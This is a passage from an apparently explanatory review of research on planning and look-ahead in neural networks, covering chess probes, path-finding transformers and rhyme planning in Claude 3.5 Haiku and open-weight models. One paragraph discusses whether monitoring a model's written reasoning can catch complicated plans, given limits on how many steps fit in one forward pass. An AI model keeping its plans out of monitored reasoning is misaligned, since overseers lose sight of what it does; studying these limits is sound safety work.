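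The larger of two versions has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, rated roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

A linear probe classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece in either colour, 13 possibilities in all. It was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. As in Othello, the labels had to be relative to the player to move.

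Karvonen then edited the model's internal board. He found the piece the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, without changing the text. On a board without that piece, only 40.5% of the unedited model's moves would be legal, mostly because it would try to move the missing piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. As a side effect, the edit made other pawns less distinct in the internal board.

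Chess-GPT learned to track the board from human games, which suggests that the championship Othello model did poorly at least partly because it had too little data. However, Chess-GPT was tested with probes and the removal of single pieces, which are easier tests than compression and detours. The games it trained on reflected the players' plans, but the probes and edits concern where the pieces are now, so they leave open whether the model represents where a player intends to move them.

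### Estimating the players' skill

A human's next move also depends on the player's skill. A strong player will probably take an undefended queen, while a beginner may overlook it. Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as input, but Chess-GPT doesn't, so if ratings help it predict the next move, it has to estimate them from the moves so far.

Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using the model's activations from turns 25 to 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. It was most accurate at the last layer, whereas probes for the board state were most accurate at layer 12. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board state and a range of possible moves while it estimates skill, and that the estimate then influences which move it picks.

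To test whether the model uses the estimate, he averaged its activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. He could then add the difference between the averages to the model's activations to raise its apparent skill, or subtract it to lower that skill. The larger model played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest Stockfish setting, with a draw counting as half a win.

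| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is much stronger evidence than the falls, since damage to a network rarely makes it play better. It also fits the results of the skill probe, which classified 99.4% of games that began with 20 random moves as the work of weak players. The model apparently treated the random opening as a sign of a weak player and continued with weak moves, although it could play much better. The added direction restored part of that ability. In normal games there was less to restore, perhaps because the players in the training data were already stronger on average than the model.

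This improvement differs from the one in *Transcendence*, where a lower sampling temperature removed scattered errors. Without retraining the model, Karvonen changed the kind of player it imitated, so the model was already capable of the stronger play.

The skill estimate matters for planning because the model learned to make it without being explicitly trained to. Imitation training led it to infer a hidden property of the people who produced the text, and its own moves then depended on that estimate. The aims of players and writers are also hidden and can also help predict what comes next, so training favours estimating them too, wherever the text reveals enough about them. Skill is a much simpler case, though. A model can play like a stronger player by giving more weight to good moves it already recognises, without representing any future moves, whereas pursuing an aim in unfamiliar circumstances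 would require working out which steps lead to it.

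## Small transformers trained to find paths in trees and graphs

Path-finding puzzles isolate the ability to work out which steps lead to a goal. The prompt lists the connections in a small graph and names a start and a goal, and the network has to write the path between them. Each prompt usually contains a new graph, so the network can't have memorised the answer. Some of these networks are small enough for researchers to identify most of the algorithm they learned.

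### Climbing a tree from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, trained on 150,000 random trees. Each tree has 16 nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, then gives the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and the root. The network learned by next-token prediction to write the nodes on the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

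Take a smaller tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5, 5→6, 5→7, 7→8 and 7→9. If the goal is 9, the path is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. At node 1 the network has to choose between 2 and 3, and nothing near node 1 shows which is right. It is easier to start from the goal, because every node has only one parent:

- Layer 1 copies each parent's name to the token of its child, so the token for 9 now also contains 7. It also copies the goal to the last token of the prompt, where the network produces its answer.
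- Layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 9 and adds the parent, 7, to the last token.
- Layer 3 does the same for 7 and adds 5.
- Layer 4 adds 3.
- Layer 5 adds 1, the node where the path now stands, so the next step is 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. Each layer after the first climbs one edge, so a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, which is five here. A three-layer network would climb only from 9 to 5, so it could not determine whether 5 lies below 2 or below 3. The first step is usually the hardest, because each node the network writes brings the goal one edge closer and starts a new forward pass.

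Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with a stricter method related to activation patching. If the attention head in layer 4 only writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. They swapped the outputs of heads between such trees, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. Unlike the patching of h4 in Leela, these swaps also test what the information represents.

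The network also solves longer paths by climbing from several nodes at once. It uses tokens it no longer needs, such as the commas in the edge list, as working memory for the extra climbs. In the small tree, the last token could collect 9, 7 and 5 while a comma collects 5, 3 and 1. Both would be finished after layer 3, and layer 4 could join them at node 5. Four layers would then cover four edges instead of three, and joining longer pieces saves more layers. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these working-memory tokens with those from another tree, performance was unaffected on paths of up to four edges and barely changed on five-edge paths, but it clearly fell on longer ones.

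The network looks ahead using these climbs, but where they don't reach far enough, it uses a heuristic that favours children that aren't leaves. At node 5 this heuristic picks 7 over the dead end 6, but at node 1 it doesn't help, because neither 2 nor 3 is a leaf.

Backward chaining is look-ahead, because the network computes later nodes first and uses them to choose the next one. It isn't search, because each node in a tree has only one parent, so working back from the goal leaves no alternatives to compare. But the goal is an input, and the same layers find the path to whichever leaf is given in the prompt. Jenner doubted that Leela's network contains a procedure that could be given a new goal in this way. However, the tree network was trained on goals throughout its trees, and the detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

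### The star graph

The same kind of training fails on a slightly different puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, attribute the failure to teacher forcing, the usual way of training language models on text. In teacher forcing, the network always sees the correct earlier part of the answer during training, even if it would have written something else.

Their graph is a star, with d arms of equal length leading out from a centre. The goal is the end of one arm. With three arms, the graph might be:

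1→2→3→4→5

1→6→7→8→9

1→10→11→12→13

If the goal is 9, the answer is 1, 6, 7, 8, 9. When the network is trained to predict 7, it is given the 6 before it, and only one edge leads on from 6. It can predict 8 and 9 the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

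Only the token 6 requires the network to trace the arm back from the goal. Once the network has learned the cheat, it can learn the tracing only from that one token, and a partly correct procedure predicts it no better than a guess. If the network gets two lookups right and the third wrong, for example, it ends up at an arbitrary node. With C possible operations at each of l steps, there are C^l combinations to try, or 10,000 for ten operations and four steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training has no way to approach the right one gradually.

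The network therefore learns to pick one of the d arms at random and follow it to the end, which is right 1/d of the time. The results for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model trained further on 200,000 examples, show this clearly. Each arm in these examples has five nodes, including the centre.

| Arms | Guessing | Teacher forcing | Path hidden in training | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
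| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The last two columns show two fixes. In the first, dummy tokens replace the revealed path during training, so the network has to predict every node from the graph alone. It then learned the nodes near the goal first, which suggests that it worked backwards. But networks without pretraining succeeded with this fix only on the smallest graph, if at all. In the second, the network writes the path from the goal to the centre. This works in almost every case, but the network no longer needs to look ahead, because there are no forks in that direction.

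When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone, it still only guessed, so the cheat does more than distract the network from that step. It lets the network predict the later tokens without learning the intermediate steps, which the network could otherwise have learned from those tokens.

### Is the failure about planning?

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that teacher forcing causes similar trouble in story-writing, where an author has to settle the resolution before writing the conflict. They did not test this, and Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the failure is much more limited. Small changes to the task let networks learn small stars with ordinary next-token training:

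- hiding or replacing random tokens of the revealed path;
- naming any node on the arm as the goal, instead of always the last one;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- training on certain branching trees and testing on stars.

All four changes give the network easier versions of the same problem. By learning to reach a goal two steps from the centre, for example, it learns part of what it needs to reach one four steps away. Some changes leave the cheat available, so the cheat can't be the whole explanation. None worked reliably as the stars got larger.

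Frydenlund also doubts that the star tests planning at all. In one experiment, the network first had to write out which arm start belongs to which arm end. Given one end of an arm, it only had to follow the edges to the other, with no choices to make, yet it learned to do so in only 4 of 80 runs. This is a good reason not to treat the star as a test of planning in general. But look-ahead requires tracing a line several steps before making the first move, so the difficulty of learning to do that still matters here.

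The trees that Brinkmann and colleagues used probably avoid the problem for the reason Frydenlund gives. They fork in many places and have goals at many depths, so many later steps still require a shorter climb from the goal. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found similarly that ordinary next-token training began to work on trees that fork at every step, given enough data or a large enough network.

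The paper mainly studies a different fix, adding output heads that predict tokens further ahead during training. A network trained to predict one extra token solved star graphs with two arms perfectly, while next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy. In a simplified two-layer version, the first layer attends to the goal and the second finds the node before it, so the network again works backwards.

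Predicting several tokens at once can also fail. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), predicting four tokens at once failed on a star graph with five arms of length five, while training a network to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks that also learn to predict their own next internal state reached close to 100% accuracy on every star tested. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes only the training data, inserting a later stretch of the path into the text as a subgoal.

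All these methods are still imitation training, so the star-graph result is evidence only against one way of imitating when the examples are all equally hard.

### A graph stored in the weights

In the experiments described above, each prompt contained a new graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, instead had a network memorise a single star-shaped graph with up to 50,000 nodes. They trained it on single edges, in both directions, and on the routes to the ends of 75% of the arms. They then named the end of one of the remaining arms and asked for the first step from the centre towards it, without showing the graph.

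Accuracy was as high as 100% on arms of six to ten steps, even when the route examples contained only the first step. By the argument about C^l combinations, the task should be hopeless at these lengths.

The explanation is how the network memorises the graph. It represents each node by a list of numbers, and during training the lists for nodes on the same arm become similar, although most of those nodes never appear together in an example. The network can then find the first step by picking the neighbour of the centre whose list best matches the goal's, which takes one comparison instead of up to ten lookups. The lists also became similar in this way in networks trained only on single edges, without any routes. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the lists so that they couldn't become similar, networks failed at the task.

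A network can thus choose the right first step towards a goal ten steps away without representing the steps in between. It can rely on what it learned about the graph in training, much as the chess networks rely on a compressed form of Stockfish's searches. A correct first step is therefore weak evidence of look-ahead when the graph is familiar. The network can also combine facts it learned separately to find the start of a route that no example showed.

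### Training examples that teach search

Saparov, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, asked which training examples lead a network to a general method. They used graphs in which branches can split and rejoin but never loop back, and the network had to name only the next node on the way to the goal. They measured difficulty by the "lookahead":

L = min(length of the path to the goal, length of the longest other branch from the start)

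If every wrong branch ends after two steps, a network can rule them all out by looking two steps ahead, even when the goal is ten steps away.

Training on randomly generated graphs worked poorly. Most of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A six-layer network trained on 883 million such examples did badly even at a lookahead of 5, which its training data included. Saparov and colleagues then built "balanced" examples, in which every lookahead was equally common and no simple heuristic revealed the answer. A network trained on these was nearly perfect on all their test graphs, which had up to 41 nodes. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing beyond that.

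To find the mechanism, they changed attention weights one at a time, recorded which changes mattered, and worked out which parts of the input those weights depended on. In almost all the examples they analysed, they found that the network used a method like the joined climbs in the tree network, but throughout the graph. Each node's token stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. In the chain 1→2→3→4→5, the token for 1 might first store only 2. Merging with the set stored at 2 adds 3, and merging with the set stored at 3, which by then includes 4 and 5, adds those two nodes.

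The reach can therefore double with each layer, from one step to two, four and eight. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses a similar process mathematically, in which the stored information covers paths of 2^J edges after J + 2 layers. The number of layers still limits how many steps a transformer can follow. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer transformer followed chains of three steps perfectly but was right only 46.1% of the time on four steps and 25.1% on five.

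A network is searching if it stores the set of nodes reachable from each neighbour of the start and picks the neighbour whose set contains the goal, because it is comparing alternatives. Saparov and colleagues may well have trained networks that do this, but they looked for merges along the correct path, which doesn't directly show that the networks followed the wrong branches and rejected them. The method can also run backwards from the goal, which makes comparison less necessary.

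Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't reliably need less training. They conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, but acknowledge that much larger models might differ from the small ones they tested.

### How many steps fit in one forward pass

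Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far ahead a model can learn to look when every training example needs the same number of steps. They used star graphs and asked only for the first node. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, large language models that they trained further on the task, reached five. They couldn't train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, but with its written reasoning switched off and a few examples in its prompt, it reached seven. These limits are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of arms.

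Xu and colleagues' small transformer fails at four steps, the number required by the shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's earlier experiments. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than Xu and colleagues suggest when they present their model's success as contradicting the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported.

Learning a method is harder for these networks than applying it. Language models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step stars never did better than guessing, but some trained on five-step stars could then solve eight-step ones. Saparov and colleagues trained small networks to handle much longer distances by mixing short and long problems, which lets a network extend a method it already has.

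Xu and colleagues find the low ceiling encouraging for people who monitor models by reading their written reasoning, since complicated plans may have to appear in the text. I am cautious about this because ordinary training text mixes easy and hard problems, which makes it more like the balanced examples than the fixed-length stars. However, GPT-5.4 learned from a great deal of such text and still reached only seven steps.

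When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the goal, the models solved twenty-step star graphs after 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues also trained networks to continue a written search that tries a branch and backs up at dead ends. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but larger graphs were still harder to learn, even with the search written out.

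### Imitating searches written out as text

A network can also learn to imitate an entire search, including the failed attempts. The network then writes out the alternatives as text, and each forward pass only has to produce the next piece of that text. Success shows that the network can search by writing out the steps, but it is not evidence that the network searches within a single forward pass.

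In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained some networks to write a record of an A-star search followed by the solution, and others to write only the solution. A-star is a standard algorithm that repeatedly explores the position with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance to the goal. In mazes, the networks that wrote out the search did better than larger solution-only networks, although they were trained on a tenth as many examples.

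In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the difference was smaller. With 45 million parameters, the network that wrote out its search found the shortest solution to 90.8% of new puzzles, compared with 86.8% for the solution-only network. A solution-only network with 757 million parameters reached 92.2%.

Imitation produced searches about as long as those of A-star. To shorten them, Lehnert and colleagues had the smaller network attempt each training puzzle 32 times. They kept the shortest attempt that ended in an optimal solution, if it was shorter than the original record, and trained the network further on the attempts they kept. After three rounds, the network, which they call Searchformer, solved 93.7% of new puzzles optimally, with searches 26.8% shorter than those of A-star. The retraining was supervised, but it went beyond pure imitation because the results of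 the network's own attempts determined its training data.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, players can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by computing (74 + 24) − (36 + 44). Twelve simple search programs produced 500,000 records of their searches, of which only 57% reached the target. A network trained on these records, which included mistakes and recoveries, solved 51.27% of new problems, while one trained on 500,000 correct solutions without the searching solved 25.73%. The first network still did slightly worse than the average of the programs it imitated.

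Training on results again improved performance further. Gandhi and colleagues improved the network by about 5 percentage points by retraining it on its own successful searches, and by about 6 with reinforcement learning that rewarded searches for being correct and short. The improved networks solved about 36% of a set of problems that the programs had failed on when they produced the training records, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the twelve programs could solve.

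## Rhyming couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku and open-weight models

The path-finding networks received their goal in the prompt, but a language model writing a rhyming couplet has to choose part of its goal. The first line determines what sound the second should end with, and the model chooses a word that fits. Couplets are also convenient to study because researchers know in advance roughly where the rhyming word will come.

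The best-known example begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised this line, writing something sensible about hunger and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have chosen "rabbit" before writing "His" and then written a line that can end that way. Improvising is risky, because a line that starts "His hunger was so strong that he" is hard to end with "rabbit".

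In the second case, forward planning is the effect of the early "rabbit" representation on the last word, and backward planning is its effect on the words in between, such as "like a starving". A researcher can test for both by changing the representation and checking whether the last word changes and whether the rest of the line changes to fit the new word.

### Features and attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a representation inside Haiku. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many represent something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular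 rhyme. The researchers labeled features by reading the passages in which they were most active.

An attribution graph traces how the active features lead to a particular output. For example, when the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph for this answer, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and features for naming a capital then together activate features for saying "Austin".

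To build the graph, the researchers replace Haiku's feed-forward layers with the transcoder and run the resulting model on the prompt. They keep the attention weights from Haiku's own run and add error terms for what the features fail to reproduce. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

The result describes the substitute network, so it only suggests how Haiku might work. To test this, the researchers changed the features' activity in Haiku itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The method takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why an attention head attended to one word rather than another.

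### "Rabbit", "habit" and "green"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers set out to show that Haiku did not plan its rhymes. They expected it to choose each rhyme only at the end of the line, where one group of features would favour words that rhyme and another would favour words that make sense.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before Haiku had written any of the second line. The candidate features then contributed to the features for saying "rabbit" at the end of that line.

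When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they also suppressed "habit" and added a "green" feature found in another poem, Haiku wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same combination had no effect when they applied it at any other token, which is a useful control for the general disruption that a strong intervention can cause.

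The "habit" line is also evidence of backward planning. The word "habit" doesn't fit after "like a starving", and the new line drops the comparison. An attribution graph for the word "like" shows a possible reason. The "rabbit" features at the newline activate features that usually precede comparisons, so suppressing "rabbit" removed one of the causes of "like".

To test this more widely, Lindsey and colleagues added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For instance, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" with one feature and the path of "a lone white rabbit" with the other. One line they present as a success for the "rabbit" feature ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

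### How much the Haiku study shows

The 70% measures how often Haiku can write towards a word that somebody else has chosen, not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder lacks features for the other words or Haiku doesn't always plan, and they can't tell which.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes. Even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. One good example can still support the claim that Haiku sometimes plans, but these limits seriously weaken any claim about how common planning is.

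Haiku represents two candidate words at once, and suppressing one leads it to use the other. Lindsey and colleagues also write that Haiku considers several alternatives, but the same pattern appeared in Leela, where weakening one move automatically made another more likely. The study doesn't show that Haiku works out which line each word would require and chooses the better one. The evidence therefore supports look-ahead with more than one candidate, but not search.

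A later Claude model may plan this couplet in the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method for turning activations into ordinary text. The method's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations before it wrote the rhyme named "rabbit" as the planned ending. Like a probe's success, the description doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Haiku has a serious drawback as evidence of what imitation alone can teach, because Anthropic trained it further after it had learned to predict text. Lindsey and colleagues think its general concept of a harmful request, for example, formed during this later fine-tuning. Planning for rhymes may well come from the earlier stage, since the internet contains a lot of verse, but the poem study examined the model only after fine-tuning.

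### Steering 23 open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Haiku, because its parameters are private. Transcoders also take days to train, even for a model of modest size. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler method on 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models come from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and have 1 to 32 billion parameters. For every size but one, the paper tests both an instruction-tuned version and the base model, which has only learned to predict text.

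They gathered first lines that end in ten different sounds, such as -ing and -ight. For each sound, 85 lines went into building the intervention and 20 into testing it. To push a model from -ing to -ight, they computed a steering vector:

s = 1.5 × (average activations on -ight lines − average activations on -ing lines)

Both averages come from the same layer and token, either the last word of the first line (the rhyme word) or the newline after it. The factor of 1.5 makes up for errors in estimating the averages. The researchers then gave the model a new line ending in -ing, added s only at that token, and let the model write the second line. They report results for the layer and token where steering worked best, so the figures are best cases.

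In one example, the first line ends with "a bird's wing", and Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two continuations diverge right after "above", well before the rhyme. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly. The exceptions were base models that rhymed badly to begin with.

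### Removing the first line

Steering could change the words in the middle of the line without making them better suited to the new rhyme, so a change there isn't enough to show backward planning. Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the second line leads to its rhyme by itself.

After a model completes a couplet about a house of reddish brick with "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then ask the model to finish "And stood for years, enduring every". Without the first line, the model has no cue to rhyme with "brick". If it still chooses an -ick word more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes, the words of the line must favour that ending. This effect can be strong. When steered towards -ain, the model ended the same couplet with "enduring sun and rain", and almost anyone would complete "sun and"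 with "rain".

All the models, including the base models, scored above chance on this test. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models generally did better than their base versions. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

The base models matter most here because they learned only by imitation. Their results show that training a model to predict text is enough for it to choose words that make a later rhyme more likely. Further training seems to strengthen this tendency.

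Subject matter could account for some of the effect. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about the night, and so is the second line, which makes "light" a likely ending even for a model that ignores rhyme. The steering vector could also carry some of this subject matter. Maar and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over many lines and replacing sets of lines in which one final word was too common. Words ending in -ip or -oat also have no obvious subject in common. But the test doesn't fully separate the effect of rhyme from the effect of subject matter.

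### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced how the rhyme affects the words before it. They steered the model at the newline and looked for points in the second line where its next-word prediction differed from the unsteered model's. In the couplet about the house, this happens after "enduring", where the unsteered model predicts "every" and the steered one predicts "sun".

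They measured the preference as the score of "sun" minus the score of "every", before the softmax. Steering raised it from −2.6 to 5.48. They then removed the steering and patched in only the outputs that two attention heads, L30H3 and L31H15, had produced under steering. This raised the preference to 4.61:

(4.61 − (−2.6)) / (5.48 − (−2.6)) = 0.89

The two heads account for 89% of the effect in this couplet, and for 59%, 66% and 93% in the three other couplets tested.

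Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the rhyme word and the newline, but their output changes the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. The feed-forward parts of the following layers turn the information into preferences for particular words. Four couplets are a small sample, and nobody knows whether other models rely on so few heads.

### Planning an answer

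Rhyme might be a special case, so Maar and colleagues also tested short answers to questions. The answer to a question about a large animal might be "an elephant" or "a whale", and the model has to write the article before the noun. For each of 20 ordered pairs of nouns, they built a steering vector from questions that suggest one noun or the other and added it near the end of a new question.

In all 23 models, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common. It also made the new noun more common, but when the question strongly suggested the old noun, the new one appeared much less often than it would in answers to questions that suggested it. The important attention heads were different from those that carried the rhyme, so the models don't seem to have one general mechanism for planning.

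The steering vector may have changed the article directly, even if the model had not planned a noun. Every question that suggests "elephant" also calls for "an", so the vector could encode "an" itself.

A small follow-up with Gemma 3 27B addresses this objection. The model read that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had to complete "Now there". It normally wrote "are 3". Steering it towards questions whose answer is 1 made it write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never went on to write "1". So in this case steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb.

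Across the test questions, the results were much weaker. Steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9.0% of cases. Steering from 1 to 3 changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. When the verb became plural but the answer stayed 1, a planned answer did not determine the verb, so the objection is hard to dismiss for the articles too.

### Where the models keep the rhyme

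In Haiku, the candidate words appeared at the newline. Maar and colleagues could steer every open model they tested at the rhyme word, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first used probes to predict the last word of the couplet. Probes at the newline did much better than probes at the words that follow it, and the advantage grew with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap in accuracy between the newline and the first word of the second line rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

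The largest Qwen3 and Llama models also had a clear gap, so probes alone would have suggested that large models in all three families store a plan at the newline. But on ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

Ma and Rui then patched the same positions, using pairs of first lines that differ only in the rhyme word, such as "fright" versus "fear". For this pair, a successful patch made the model complete "and hoped that" with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" instead of "fright". The table gives the share of completions that rhymed with the substituted word when they patched all layers at once.

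| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In every other model tested, patching the newline changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. The probes had found information at the newline that the models hardly used. A likely explanation is that the newline attends to the rhyme word for other reasons and picks up its sound as a side effect.

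Gemma 3 27B is different. Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time and found that patching the rhyme word has an effect in the early layers, but that this effect abruptly disappears around layer 30. At the same depth, patching the newline starts to have an effect, which peaks at 63% in layer 33. By then, the model has copied the rhyme sound to the newline, and later words get it mainly from there.

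Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying. Ma and Rui changed the rhyme word, recorded what these heads then wrote to the newline, and inserted only that into an otherwise unchanged run. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with the 63% peak. Doing the same with random sets of heads never produced it.

These percentages are rough because they rest on only five pairs of prompts, and the effect at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, not the words leading up to it, so their patching tests only forward planning. They also caution that the information at the newline might affect the rhyme only when a researcher inserts it.

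An experiment by Maar and colleagues makes this last possibility unlikely. Without inserting anything, they prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to certain tokens. The model still rhymed well when they blocked only the rhyme word or only the newline, but not when they blocked both. The newline must therefore hold enough information to produce the rhyme in normal use, although the model can also go back to the rhyme word.

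### Rereading a rhyme or choosing a word

Any model that rhymes has to use the sound of the first line's last word. Replacing "fright" with "fear" in an early layer is almost the same as replacing it in the prompt, so it would change the last word of the second line whether or not the model plans. Success at the rhyme word therefore shows only that the model uses information already in the prompt. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning because the sound of the first line's rhyme word is also a property of the upcoming word. It is a much weaker finding than "rabbit" at the newline in Haiku, because "rabbit" appears nowhere in the first line and something in the model had to select it.

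It also matters when the model reads the rhyme sound. If it goes back to the rhyme word only near the end of the second line, it has already written most of the line without regard to the rhyme and can adjust only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen describe Qwen-3 models as doing roughly this. A sound also guides the line less than a specific word does. The phrase "like a starving" sets up the word "rabbit", but not everything that rhymes with "grab it".

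A model that goes back to the rhyme word could still be planning. The tree network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied goes back to the goal in its prompt before every step and works out the route again. A language model could likewise return to "grab it" at each word, arrive at "rabbit" again, and choose a next word that leads there. Patching the newline wouldn't detect this kind of planning, so researchers would need to find "rabbit" represented at the words in between and show that changing it changes the line.

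The test that removes the first line is still good evidence that even base models choose some words to suit an upcoming rhyme, because it doesn't depend on where the model gets its information. It is not good evidence that they have already chosen the rhyming word.

The newline results in the two Gemma models also show that a model can store the rhyme sound at the newline, ahead of time, and use it from there. In Gemma 2 9B, the stored sound seems to be tied to the coming rhyme. Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words ending in -ight and on the newline after a first line with that ending, but not on the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. However, when they tried to steer the two models towards "night" rather than "light", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. These models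 therefore seem to store mostly a sound, though the larger one may also store some preference for a particular word.

Haiku remains the clearest case of a model that selects a particular word early and writes towards it, and researchers have not shown the same in a base model. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to reproduce the newline effect in the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and found that interventions at the newline did nothing. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gave the carrot line to an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which reached "habit" by improvising. The Gemma and Llama models are all very small, so their size could explain why they didn't plan as Haiku does. These results are therefore little evidence about whether a large base model would need further training to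 do so.

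## Planning over short spans in Qwen-3 and Gemma-2

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires a model to prepare only for a word that comes almost at once, rather than a whole line later as in rhyming. Hanna and Ameisen used such small choices to study how planning develops as models grow. They tested five instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

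### "An" before "accountant"

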